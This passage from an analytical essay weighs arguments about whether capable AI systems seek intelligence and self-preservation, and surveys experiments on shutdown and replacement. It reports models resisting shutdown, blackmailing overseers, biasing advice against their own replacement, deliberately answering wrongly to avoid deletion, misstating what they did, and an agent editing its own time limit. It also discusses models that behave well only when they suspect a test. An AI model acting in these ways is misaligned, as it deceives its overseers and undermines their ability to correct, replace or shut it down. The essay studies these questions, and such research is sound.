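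Anthropic's account contains no example of this, or of Claude refusing to work on its successors because their goals might differ from its own. Some models have tried to avoid replacement in tests, but a system could do that and still willingly help to design its replacement. The closest thing to unrequested self-improvement may be an incident that the Japanese company Sakana AI reported in 2024. When its research agent's experiments hit a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The change would have given the agent more time for its current task, but would not have made it more intelligent.

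Refusal would be hard to recognise if a system disguised it as poor work. Salib lists illusory results among the ways an AI might sabotage research, and both models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, a practice Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. But the models' written reasoning shows them trying to raise the score, as they had been told to, which is more like an agent pursuing its assigned task than one protecting its goals from a successor.

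Anthropic considers it possible that future models will be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they can't solve alignment. But it also warns that small faults in today's models could grow as each generation builds the next. This would be goal drift across generations, and it could happen without any model noticing that its successor had different goals.

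## Intelligence as a goal in itself

C1, the conclusion that a capable agent will seek self-improvement, would also follow if agents wanted intelligence for its own sake, as some people study mathematics without planning to use it. The discussion of this idea mixes three claims that need different support:

- An agent could value intelligence for its own sake.
- An agent that thought hard about its goals would come to value intelligence for its own sake.
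- Competition would favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake, whatever other agents conclude about their goals.

An agent could plausibly seek intelligence as a goal in itself. The orthogonality thesis, which people usually present as the opposing view, implies this, since intelligence is one of the many final goals it allows. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, because planning works the same way whatever the goal is. They could plan just as well if the alien paid for intelligence.

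However, "valuing intelligence" could mean several things. One agent might want to be as intelligent as possible itself, while another wants as much intelligence as possible to exist anywhere. If a hundred cleverer programs could run on the hardware each agent uses, only the second agent would give it up. A mind could also grow in endless directions, since it could spend forever on one branch of mathematics and never reach another. Agents that all valued intelligence could therefore still want different things and fight over the same computers.

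### Land's will to think

Nick Land is a British philosopher with many readers in Silicon Valley, according to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the main passage of Land's essay "Against Orthogonality". Most writers treat the drives that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, as instrumental goals. Land holds that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one.

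Pollack finds this account of where goals come from plausible. Sex, for example, is a means of reproduction, but people want it even when they use contraception. But the example gives little support to Land's conclusion, because evolution turned many means into ends, including food, sex, friendship and status, and intelligence was at most one of them. Contraception also shows that people can keep a goal when it no longer serves its original purpose, and an AI system might likewise keep a pointless goal.

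Land gives a different argument in "Will-to-Think", starting from a well-known thought experiment. Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he opposes killing now and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could understand only afterwards. Land calls the desire to take this pill the *will to think*.

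Land asks whether we should trust anything above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks answering yes is self-defeating, because anyone who defends that answer is already relying on thought. He argues that a superior mind would be better at solving any problem we have, so whatever we want, we should create one first. He concludes that a superior mind is what we really want.

That last step doesn't follow, because an agent can need intelligence for every goal it has without valuing intelligence for its own sake. In the question Land himself asks, he treats intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. People can also use thought without putting it above everything else. The climber under falling rocks, for example, can decide beforehand to move first and think later.

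One critic of the essay pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options. Gandhi could also look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values, or first work out what preserving them would mean. A defender replied that this extra thinking would probably change his values too. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that they would come to value intelligence more.

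Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately impolite reply to Land, criticizes his position as one that "immunizes itself against reasons". The charge has some force here. If all thinking counts as agreement with Land, then so does every objection, and no objection could succeed.

### What reflection does to goals

A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, restates Land's view in plainer terms. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but rejects the expectation that a mind which keeps improving itself will stay devoted to a simple goal it picked up in training.

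An agent has to understand its goal in terms of concepts, and learning changes those concepts. Suppose an agent starts out thinking of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds paper together. If it later comes to describe the world in terms of atoms, it has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as paperclips. It may have to decide whether a clip too small to hold any paper is still a paperclip, or whether paperclips can exist in a world without paper. The original goal doesn't settle these questions, so two agents that began with the same goal could end up making different things.

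Readers of the essay disagreed about how much new concepts change people's goals. One said that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. The difference may be whether the goal depended on the old belief. Someone who prays to please God has no reason to continue after losing that belief, but enjoying a painting doesn't depend on a theory of matter.

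The essay also suggests that a highly intelligent agent would notice that its goal was an accident of training. But learning where a goal came from gives an agent no reason to drop it unless the agent already cares about the origins of its goals. Parents who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children don't usually stop loving them. As Bostrom argues, an agent has a reason to protect its current goals from change.

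An agent's goals may be difficult to protect from change, especially if it doesn't keep them in one identifiable place. Several readers replied that AI safety researchers already worry about this. If they are right, the goals are likely to drift, but we can't infer the direction of drift from the difficulty of preventing it.

### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. Her position lies between Bostrom's view that goals and intelligence are independent and Land's view that goals converge as intelligence rises. In the geometric terms used for these views, Bostrom's is orthogonal, Land's is diagonal and Taylor's is oblique.

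Part of the argument concerns consistency. Less intelligent agents often have preferences that conflict, and becoming more intelligent tends to remove the conflicts. Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago go round in a circle, can escape by reversing any one of them:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order | Favourite city |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago | Memphis |
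| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis | New York |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York | Chicago |

In every case, becoming consistent changes what the traveller wants, so goals aren't independent of intelligence. But goals needn't converge either, because three travellers who started with the same preferences could end up with three different favourites.

Taylor finds the same pattern in *logical induction*, a mathematical model of how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so nothing forces their probabilities to settle on one particular value. Those probabilities still change as the reasoner makes its beliefs more consistent. Taylor argues that an agent's values may behave similarly, changing as the agent thinks without converging on a single answer.

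Weaker evidence comes from people. Taylor observes that some unusual ethical views, such as the view that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious, are more common among people who have thought longer about the questions. But people who spend years on such questions also tend to read the same books and talk to each other, which may have changed their minds, rather than the thinking itself.

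Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, which the pilot can't ignore but doesn't have to follow. Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, but admits it is unclear what this number measures. The researcher Wei Dai replied that the practical conclusion hardly changes, because it still matters which values superintelligent agents have as long as they don't all end up with the same ones.

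### Whether competition favours a love of intelligence

Land has another argument, which doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. He asks whether agents that put thinking first will beat those that put something above it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds its main case on this question. It argues that a claw helps an animal in one way of life but intelligence helps in many, so competition should turn intelligence from a means into an end.

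The essay adds that a narrow goal is a burden. An agent devoted to paperclips has to keep its idea of a paperclip stable as its other concepts change, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It has to do this while defending itself against rivals that pursue capability directly.

The usual reply is that the paperclip-maker can pursue capability too, as a means of making paperclips. According to the essay, it can, but its motives probably would not stay consistent over a long contest, in which even a small disadvantage could matter.

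But loving intelligence can also hold an agent back, because it will pursue intelligence even when something else would help it more. Suppose an agent that reinvests everything in the best available way grows by 10% a year, and a patient paperclip-maker loses a hundredth of that growth by keeping its goal intact. An agent that loves intelligence would lose a tenth of it by doing more thinking than it can use.

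| Agent | Yearly growth | Time to fall to half its relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests only in growth | 10% | Does not fall |
| Values paperclips | 9.9% | About 760 years |
| Values intelligence | 9% | About 76 years |

In this example, the paperclip-maker outgrows the agent that values intelligence for its own sake. Different numbers would reverse the result, and nobody has measured either loss. In every case, though, the agent that does best wastes nothing and adds intelligence only when the benefit outweighs the resources used. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another essay that appeals to selection, describes the spread of genes as the hidden goal behind human morality. If selection pushes agents towards one final goal, spreading seems a better candidate than intelligence.

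A narrow goal can also save effort. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that an agent doesn't need to learn about features of its environment that are irrelevant to its goal. A system built only to run a warehouse can ignore poetry and astronomy, which a rival trying to understand everything would have to study.

One reader of the 2026 essay gave the counterexample of ants, which evolve slowly but are extremely successful because they suit their surroundings. Simple programs could copy themselves in moments and take useful parts from their competitors, so huge numbers of them might beat a few very intelligent agents. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

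Another reader generalized the objection. Thinking uses energy, so competition tends to eliminate any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. The winners might then resemble locusts, machines just clever enough to spread through space and consume whatever energy they find. Defenders replied that intelligence also finds new energy, and that people have gained abilities no ant has. Both sides can be right at different times, because intelligence is very useful while there are new resources to discover and less useful once every competitor knows how to use them all. The fruit flies that became better at surviving on poor food and worse at learning are a small example of the second situation.

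### Why selection might not have time to work

Selection also needs agents that differ from each other, pass on their differences and compete for long enough. Living things meet these conditions because they can't copy themselves perfectly. Software can copy itself much more accurately. Suppose each copy of an agent's goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental damage each year. A single copy has a 63% chance of being damaged within 1,000 years. If the agent keeps three copies, compares them every year and restores any that differs from the other two, it loses the goal only if at least two are damaged in the same year. The chance of that happening within 1,000 years is about 0.3%.

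Such checks prevent copying errors, but they can't stop an agent from reinterpreting a goal it has stored perfectly. Even so, they would leave less variation for selection to act on than there is in animals.

The contest might also end early, because an agent with a foolish goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent any rival from appearing. The essay treats this objection as very serious, but argues that staying dominant would itself be a very hard intellectual problem. The winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants, perhaps across a whole solar system.

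This makes intelligence useful to the winner, as instrumental convergence already implies, but gives the winner no reason to value intelligence for its own sake. An agent could think enough to stay in charge and use its remaining resources to make paperclips, with no competitor to displace it.

In the discussion that followed, the author compared such an agent to the Roman and British empires. Each dominated much of its world, then weakened, and competition resumed among its parts. But empires depended on officials and subjects with their own aims. An agent that filled every post with a copy of itself would have less of this trouble, though copies far apart might learn different things and become rivals. Another reader thought lasting dominance might be easier than the essay assumes, because the largest organised powers have tended to control a growing share of the world's resources. The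 argument from selection is therefore most plausible if many agents compete for a long time and none quickly gets far ahead.

### Does any of this refute the orthogonality thesis?

Some readers objected that the essay attacks a claim nobody makes. They said the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so showing that some minds are more likely to win can't refute it. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is a claim about design, namely that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. This could be true for an engineer who fully understood intelligence, even if competition among trained systems favoured only a few goals.

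The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible and disputes only that we should expect one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that people concerned about AI often defend the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then treat it as likely. If the argument from selection worked, it would make some predictions about AI less likely but would not contradict the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it.

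### Whether the winner would be good

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says that a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive. But it also suggests that a future without people at its centre could still be valuable, because understanding and beauty may not depend on human brains.

The growth of intelligence might be good, but it can't be good merely because intelligent agents outcompete others. If locust-like machines outcompeted them instead, hardly anyone who admires intelligence would call the result good. Anyone who thinks the growth of intelligence is good and the spread of such machines is bad must be judging them by something other than competitive success.

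Pollack draws a different conclusion from Land's picture of nature. If nature has no higher purpose, nobody is obliged to adopt the goals it happens to favour, and people may choose their own, such as healthy and happy societies or love of their neighbours. An agent devoted to intelligence might keep people alive out of curiosity, but the argument from selection gives it no reason to.

### How to tell the two agents apart

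One reader agreed with the essay but had trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on. This is hard because an agent that seeks intelligence only as a means can behave exactly like one that values it for its own sake. To tell them apart, observers would need a situation in which the two would choose differently.

Suppose one agent values intelligence and another values paperclips. Each runs a factory that makes a million paperclips a year and will last another 100 years. Someone offers each a huge increase in intelligence, on condition that all paperclip production stops forever. The agent that values intelligence accepts. The other refuses, because it would lose 100 million paperclips and gain nothing it cares about.

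A slightly different offer would hide the difference. If production stopped for only ten years and then doubled, the paperclip agent would make 180 million paperclips instead of 100 million, so it would accept too. The following offers show which choices reveal something:

| Offer | Agent that values paperclips | Agent that values intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence, but production stops for ten years and then doubles | Accepts | Accepts |
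| More intelligence, but production stops forever | Refuses | Accepts |
| Double production, but no further gain in intelligence | Accepts, unless it expected to do better by improving itself | Refuses |
| More intelligence for the last hour before permanent shutdown, at the price of that hour's production | Refuses | Accepts |

Accepting the permanent ban doesn't prove that an agent values intelligence for its own sake. An agent that wanted staples would also accept, because it doesn't care about paperclips and could use the extra intelligence to make more staples. The last-hour offer is a better test if the agent has to give up something it wants. The agent has no time left to use the intelligence for anything else, so a staple-maker would refuse if accepting meant losing an hour's production of staples.

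An agent's choice also depends on its beliefs. If the paperclip agent thinks it could make ten times as many paperclips by becoming more intelligent, it should accept the "permanent" ban whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of escaping it. It would then make the same choice as an agent that loves intelligence.

*The Obliqueness Thesis* gives a general reason for this. An agent's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so a change in one can cancel out a change in the other. Imagine a walker who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 4 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is 2 and the expected loss is 1. A second walker thinks there is an 80% chance of rain but minds getting wet only a quarter as much, so the expected gain is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.4. The gain is twice the loss in both cases, so both walkers take umbrellas.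 Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell that their beliefs and desires differ.

Testers could partly solve this problem by varying how hard the ban is to escape. As escape became harder, the paperclip agent should start to refuse the offer, while the agent that values intelligence should keep accepting. But this works only if both agents believe what the testers tell them. An agent that suspected a test might refuse an upgrade it wanted if it expected people to switch off any agent that seemed too eager to become smarter.

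## Whether abler AI systems seek to stay in operation, and which ones do

Self-preservation is easier to test for than a desire for intelligence. Researchers can tell an AI system that a newer model is about to replace it and see what it does. Two views of where self-preservation comes from lead to different predictions.

Instrumental convergence suggests that self-preservation should grow with ability. Staying in operation serves almost any goal, and an abler system is more likely to notice this and better at acting on it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued instead that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. Animals have one because those that made no effort to stay alive left few descendants. On this view, ability alone should make no difference, and a system would protect itself only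 if something else, such as its training, led it to.

The usual reply is that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself, because a machine that counts sand has to keep running to count it. But whether an able system acts on this depends on its other goals. An assistant that mainly wanted to do what its operators asked would understand that they wanted it to stop, and would stop. So if tests find no link between ability and self-preservation, that counts against the idea that intelligence by itself makes AI systems protect themselves, but it doesn't refute P2, which is only the claim that survival serves almost any goal.

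An early result seemed to favour the first prediction. In 2023, Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires and found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their current goals (recounted in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, 2026). Models with more training on human feedback were also more likely to answer that they would avoid shutdown. But questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, and they are even weaker now that companies have trained models to deny such preferences.

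### The same decision from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system changes when the model is cast as the system being replaced. The study generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company is deciding whether to replace its AI system with one that scores up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each of 23 models faced every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a model whose advice depended only on the scores would give the same advice in both roles.

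The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when the model was the old system, and installing the new one when the model was the new one. In one example, a model that was the old system wrote in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests. It then decided to bring up stability and the difficulty of integration, which nobody had mentioned, and advised the company to keep the old system.

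Rates ran from 3.5% to 77.7%, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. The following models show how little the rate had to do with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions:

| Model | Science score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
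| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 66.2% |

Across all 23 models, the correlation between science scores and self-preservation is about −0.2. Science scores would then account for only about 5% of the variation in self-preservation, and with so few models, even that could be due to chance.

A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would argue against its own role just as often. Most of the models that Migliarini and colleagues examined for this hardly ever argued against their own role. When the researchers asked models to judge the same scores as an outsider, the verdicts tended to match the ones the models had given as the replacement. The models with the highest rates departed from their outsider verdict mainly when they were the system in use, so the bias is more against being replaced than in favor of being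 installed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, arguing against its own role in about 24% of scenarios. In another test, which used real models' published scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Its low rate may reflect deference more than good judgement.

Longer reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a rate of 70% on its lowest reasoning setting, 55% on the middle one and 38% on the highest. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, cut its rate from 86% to 42%. This is some evidence against the prediction that self-preservation comes from working out that survival is useful, because more reasoning should then have increased self-preservation. Some models may have used the extra reasoning to work out that they were in a test, but when the researchers suppressed the internal signals of that suspicion in two models,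 neither became more self-preserving.

An important weakness of the test is that a model told to be the company's current system may argue for that system because it is playing a role. Telling the model to accept replacement cut the rate from 77% to 32% in one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33% to 3% in a version trained to reason.

Some models also seemed more willing to be replaced if their lineage would continue. Both versions resisted less when the prompt described the new system as a further-trained version of the old one. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%.

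### A simulated struggle for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for food. Every move uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents and take what they have. Nobody told them to survive, but they gathered energy and, when it was plentiful, reproduced. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models pick up survival habits from human writing. If so, AI could have inherited something from human evolution even if LeCun and Zador are right that AI itself never evolved.

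The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, so the problem may grow as AI improves, but their results hardly support this. In one test, two agents started with very little energy and nothing to gather. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area and warned that entering it would be fatal.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Entered the poison as told |
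|---|---|---|
| *Larger models* | | |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% |
| *Smaller models* | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 83% |

Two of the four larger models attacked, and so did one of the four smaller ones. GPT-4.1 is newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, yet it never attacked. In the poison test, three of the four larger models always followed instructions while three of the four smaller ones usually held back, which is the opposite of what we would expect if self-preservation grew with ability.

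The agents that held back may not have been disobeying either, since an agent killed by the poison couldn't bring back treasure. Even the agents that entered the poison got only about half as far as those with a safe route.

The samples are also very small. Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model. A model with a 25% chance of attacking in each trial would have an 18% chance of never attacking in six (0.75<sup>6</sup>), so a zero in the table is weak evidence that a model won't attack. Adding one sentence that described the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed instinct.

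### Telling an AI system to stop

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research tested AI models in situations where continuing a task conflicted with being shut down or replaced. Some models interfered with the shutdown, and some tried to blackmail the person responsible for it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that the rates differed greatly between developers, which suggests that the behavior comes from training choices rather than something all language models share. It also stresses that the situations were contrived, since the researchers often removed every harmless way out. Extra training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut Claude's blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models never or almost never resort to blackmail in the original version.

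Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda objected that a shutdown test may just give a model conflicting instructions. If a model is told to finish a set of problems and then told that it will be shut down partway through, it may be unclear which takes priority. Thorstad reports that when the user told models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and OpenAI's o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Conflicting instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. Thorstad adds that most of the results for the twelve other models in the study could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

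A model may also doubt that a request to stop is genuine. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into records of unfinished programming work and gave seven recent models a way to check that each one came from the operator. They had already run a smaller version of the test without the check. Separately, they hid fake requests in files that the models read, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for one set of difficult tasks:

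| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models in the test, almost always stopped when they could verify the request. When it couldn't verify the request, Fable 5 kept working almost a quarter of the time, but it was also very hard to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to stop, no matter who asked. A system that ignores an unverified request may therefore be protecting its task from sabotage, and refusal counts alone are not enough to tell whether it is doing that or trying to preserve itself.

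Some models kept working even after confirming that a request to stop was genuine, and the reasons they gave often concerned unfinished work. On another set of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to stop 1.6% of the time when asked near the beginning of a task and 6.1% when asked near the end. A system that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist early on, so this looks more like a reluctance to leave a job nearly done. But the test can't detect an agent that prevents the request from being sent, for example by misleading its operator, and a very able agent might do that.

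### What the newest models protect

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several of the newest, in simulated jobs where the agent had to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent had to report a fault in its own dose checks, knowing that the report would get it switched off. Agents resisted in 26% of the 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those runs the step the operator needed never happened.

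Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted least, at 4%, and its older Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, at 64%. Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the three lowest rates, and they were probably the most capable models tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. So the newest evidence doesn't support the prediction that the most capable models resist most. It doesn't show that capability reduces resistance either, because those three models also had some of the most recent safety training. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, resisted less than ten of the others, and Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted more than the older Haiku 4.5.

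The total also counts very different kinds of behaviour as resistance. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a resistance rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person who had delegated it, which may be sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its resistance cases, for example by misstating what it had done. In 35% of resistance cases across all models, the agent promised a step but never took it.

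To find out what the agents were protecting, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the cost:

| The agent's job | More resistance | Less resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Label examples for training a deception detector | The detector will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another AI or a person: 7% |
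| Delete its own memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Mark which services must survive a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

The first pair is the clearest evidence of self-preservation, because only the consequence for the agent changed. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers far more often when a good score would end them. The last two pairs are evidence against self-preservation. Agents went to more trouble to save a clinic's notes than to save themselves, and they protected an ordinary tool at least as readily as themselves, though the difference in that pair could be chance.

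The agent also resisted less when the threat was milder. It blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced restrictions instead. Resistance that the agent justified by its own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while resistance it justified by the task stayed at 12%. This is good evidence that at least two separate tendencies contribute to the resistance. The agents also resisted giving up access or computing power more than any other request, including shutdown. This fits the idea in P2 that resources serve many goals, though some types of request were tested in only a few scenarios.

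The researchers could read three models' private reasoning, which in two cases described nearly every run as a test. Those two models still resisted in 29% and 48% of runs, but nobody knows whether they would resist in a real hospital.

### Training for and against self-preservation

If self-preservation comes from training, developers should be able to add or remove it without making a model more or less capable. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on written answers that defended its continued operation. The habit carried over to 36 new conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one, the model worked at a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about a technical problem, but the model kept recommending that the university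 leave the model running.

The habit was strongest when the training answers stated why the model's continued operation mattered. It was also stronger when another company's model wrote the final versions of those answers than when Qwen rewrote them itself. Training on the other company's versions lowered the model's science score more, so in this case the more self-preserving model was less capable.

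Training can also reduce self-interested behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated an experiment in which a larger Qwen model was trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, and it then misbehaved less in tests that tempted it to act in its own interest. The training also lowered its science score, but mixing in ordinary answers that the model had written itself recovered most of the loss and kept misbehaviour low. These results support LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence and self-preservation are separable. They give less support to their expectation that AI will therefore lack a drive for self-preservation, since training on a modest amount of text was enough to produce one.

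Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for self-preservation in AI as "weakly plausible" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The label describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the danger. It rests on two studies of models available up to mid-2025, both using artificial crises, so the models might have been playing a role or following hints. Uuk and colleagues also point out that neither study tested for subtler behaviour, such as hiding an ability. The knowledge test in SurvAIval was able to detect some behaviour of this kind, but it is still a simulation.

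### Which models remain in use

Anything an AI system does to protect itself has so far had little effect on how long it stays in operation, because companies decide when to retire a model. Building more capable models helps a company's product line survive, since customers can otherwise move to a rival's. But a better model from the same company is also the most likely reason for an individual model to be retired, and today's models help to build their successors.

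A model can stay in use because people like it, even when a more capable one is available. When OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's warmer manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o gained about six months because people liked it, without needing to plan for this or want it.

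Price can also keep a less capable model in use, since some jobs don't need the best one available. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to play every human in their 2026 study. Models whose developers have published their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to retire, because anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can keep running them, however outdated they are.

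A company can run a retired model again if it keeps the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The SurvAIval result on restriction and deletion suggests that such a promise might help if models know about it and believe it.

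A company can also withhold an abler model because of its behaviour. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Its problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the product line continued without it.

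### Would selection favour selfish AI?

LeCun and Zador's argument depends on AI having no evolutionary history, but AI systems may be acquiring one. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. Land expects selection to favour a love of intelligence, but Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that spread them at the expense of others, including people, whether or not they intend to.

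AI systems clearly differ enough for selection to act on them, since rates of resistance in SurvAIval ran from 4% to 64%. It is less clear that they pass the differences on to their successors. Breeders of animals estimate the effect of selection with a simple formula,

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose the models that companies keep developing resist shutdown 10 percentage points more often than average. The average then rises by 5 points per generation if successors inherit half of that difference, and stays the same if they inherit none of it.

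So far, inheritance between versions looks weak. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, the rate rose from 20% in GPT-5.1 to 61% in GPT-5.2. In SurvAIval, it fell from 64% in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% in Gemini 4 Argon. Developers retrain each generation and can change a great deal at once, which no animal population can do. Hendrycks's argument applies better to copies of a single model, which inherit everything. Selection could work quickly among them if agents could spread by themselves, or if users kept copying whichever version was hardest to give up.

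The differences must also affect how well systems spread, which depends on what people reward. GPT-4o's reprieve fits Hendrycks's account fairly well, because its manner made users attached to it and this kept it running, whether or not the attachment was good for them. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, since reported deception helped keep it off the market. People have bred animals for tameness for thousands of years, and they could select AI systems for accepting shutdown. Hendrycks recommends giving AI systems better motives and building institutions that reward cooperation, but he worries that a company under pressure from rivals will deploy a less scrupulous system if that system earns more.

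Selection by testing can also miss models that hide their resistance, a problem that dog breeders rarely face. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, 20 of which would resist shutdown, and half of those 20 behave well whenever they suspect a test. If the company rejects every model it catches, 90 remain, and 10 of them would still resist. The share of resisters has fallen from 20% to 11%, but the test can't detect any of those that remain. If the company builds its next generation from those 90 and uses the same test, it may find no resistance and wrongly conclude that resistance has been bred out.

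## What follows for people and the natural environment

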